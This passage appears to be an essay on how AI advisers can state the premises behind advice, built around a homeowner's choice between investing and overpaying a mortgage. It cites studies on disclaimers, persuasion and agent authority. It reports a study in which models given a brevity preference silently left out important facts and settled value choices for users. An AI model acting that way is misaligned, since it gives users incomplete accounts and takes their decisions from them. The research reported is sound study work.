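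A warning can also make people distrust good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people solve logic problems and estimate the number of beans in a jar, with advice from GPT-4o. The researchers tried a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. These reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally led people to ignore useful advice too. Only the disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad, and it did so only on the logic problems.

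A specific premise, such as "This assumes your job is secure", should work better because it gives a homeowner with a secure job no reason to doubt the advice. This is untested, and even specific premises will stop working if an answer names too many. Until there is better evidence, a reasonable default is to name one or two premises in the answer itself.

A clause naming the premise is enough when the user can easily work out what to do if it's false. If they can't, the assistant should give a conditional recommendation. Someone who learns that advice to invest depends on having a secure job may not realise that the alternative is to build up savings, and might overpay the mortgage instead, which would leave them with even less cash to live on. The assistant should ask questions only when it can't give a useful answer without more information, or when a mistake would be hard to undo.

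### Hard cases

The user may reject a well-supported fact. Suppose the homeowner insists that an index fund can't lose more than a few per cent in a year. The assistant should say that this is false, because such funds have fallen much further in some years. It shouldn't say "If you believe shares can't fall far, invest everything", because that would treat a mistake as a reasonable alternative. It can still make the advice depend on how the homeowner would react to a large fall, because that is for them to judge.

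The correction should be brief and stick to the evidence. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed US defence spending with chatbots that gave the same accurate facts but appealed to either pacifist or fiscally conservative values. People whose values the chatbot appealed to moved towards its position, but the others tended to move away from it. This exploratory study covered only one topic, but it suggests that telling a cautious homeowner "bold investors know that markets fall" could make the fact harder to accept.

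If the homeowner still disagrees, the assistant can state its own view once more and help with what they decide, since it is their money. Forethought's draft takes much the same position, except for requests that would break the assistant's rules against causing harm.

The user may instead reject a value premise. If the homeowner replies "I'd hate to lose money, even for a while", the assistant should drop its own weighting and work out what follows from theirs. It can mention once that overpaying means giving up about £22,200 if shares return 6%, because the homeowner may not know how much certainty costs, but repeating the case for investing after that would put pressure on them.

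People seem to care more about whether an adviser shares their values than whether it agrees with their choice. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured 121 people's values with a questionnaire and showed them three AI advisers' answers to everyday dilemmas. People most often chose to consult the adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour (40% of choices), rather than the one that agreed with them on both. They may have wanted a challenge they could take seriously. For a homeowner who values certainty, that might be the argument that cash savings would protect them better than overpaying the mortgage if they lost their job.

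The homeowner's authority over their own values doesn't extend to other people's. If half of the £300 belongs to a partner who hates debt, the assistant should ask what the partner thinks, even if the homeowner finds the question annoying.

A user may also want a one-word answer. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 questions where leaving out certain facts could lead to a harmful or costly decision. When an assistant's memory included the line "Prefers short, simple answers", every model omitted important facts more often. The rate rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. In 78–96% of these cases, the answer gave no sign that anything was missing.

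The same line made models more likely to settle questions of value. On 20 choices that depended on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 33%. Without the line, models almost never did this. When users asked a model directly to keep it simple, even GPT-6 Luna picked an option in 30% of answers.

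Cahyono found that a short answer can still include what matters. Gemini's 23-word answer about where to put a petrol generator out of the rain still included the warning to place it well away from the house. Telling models not to omit important information mostly led them to add a statement that something had been left out. Having them list the essential points before writing the short answer restored more of the missing content in four of the five models. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and Cahyono didn't show that the omissions led people to make worse decisions.

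Adding "if your job is secure and you could live with a loss" to "Invest" is worth hundreds of pounds on the figures above. Once the homeowner has seen those conditions, "Invest" alone is enough. For a choice between two batteries, the assistant can give a one-word answer from the start.

The hardest case is an agent that acts without showing its advice. Suppose the homeowner tells an AI agent to "do something sensible" with £300 a month, and the agent sets up a payment. The homeowner sees no recommendation, so they can't object to its premises before the money moves.

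The agent should then consider how easily the homeowner could undo the action. If it puts the first £300 into savings and reports what it assumed, the homeowner can easily reverse the decision. Money paid into a mortgage is often hard to get back, so the agent should ask before making the first overpayment. Jain's rule of blocking an action until someone has settled its decisive premises makes most sense for actions like this. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI similarly tells agents to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate.

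An agent may need permission as well as information, because sharing someone's values is not enough to justify acting on their behalf. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer can be valuable because it changes what the agent has authority to do. The homeowner might agree that overpaying is best and still not want software to move the money. In the study by Park and colleagues, people rejected all the AI advisers in 12% of choices about consulting one, but in 38% of choices about letting one act for them.

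After acting, the agent can keep a record that links each premise to the actions that depend on it. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) extracts the unstated assumptions in AI-written code, links each one to the lines it affects, and lets a developer revise an assumption and update only those lines. A similar record for the homeowner might show "job secure" next to the monthly payment. If they changed this to "job insecure", the agent would stop the payment and suggest building up savings. Few people may open such a record, so the agent should also raise a decisive premise again when new information casts doubt on it, such as a month without a salary.
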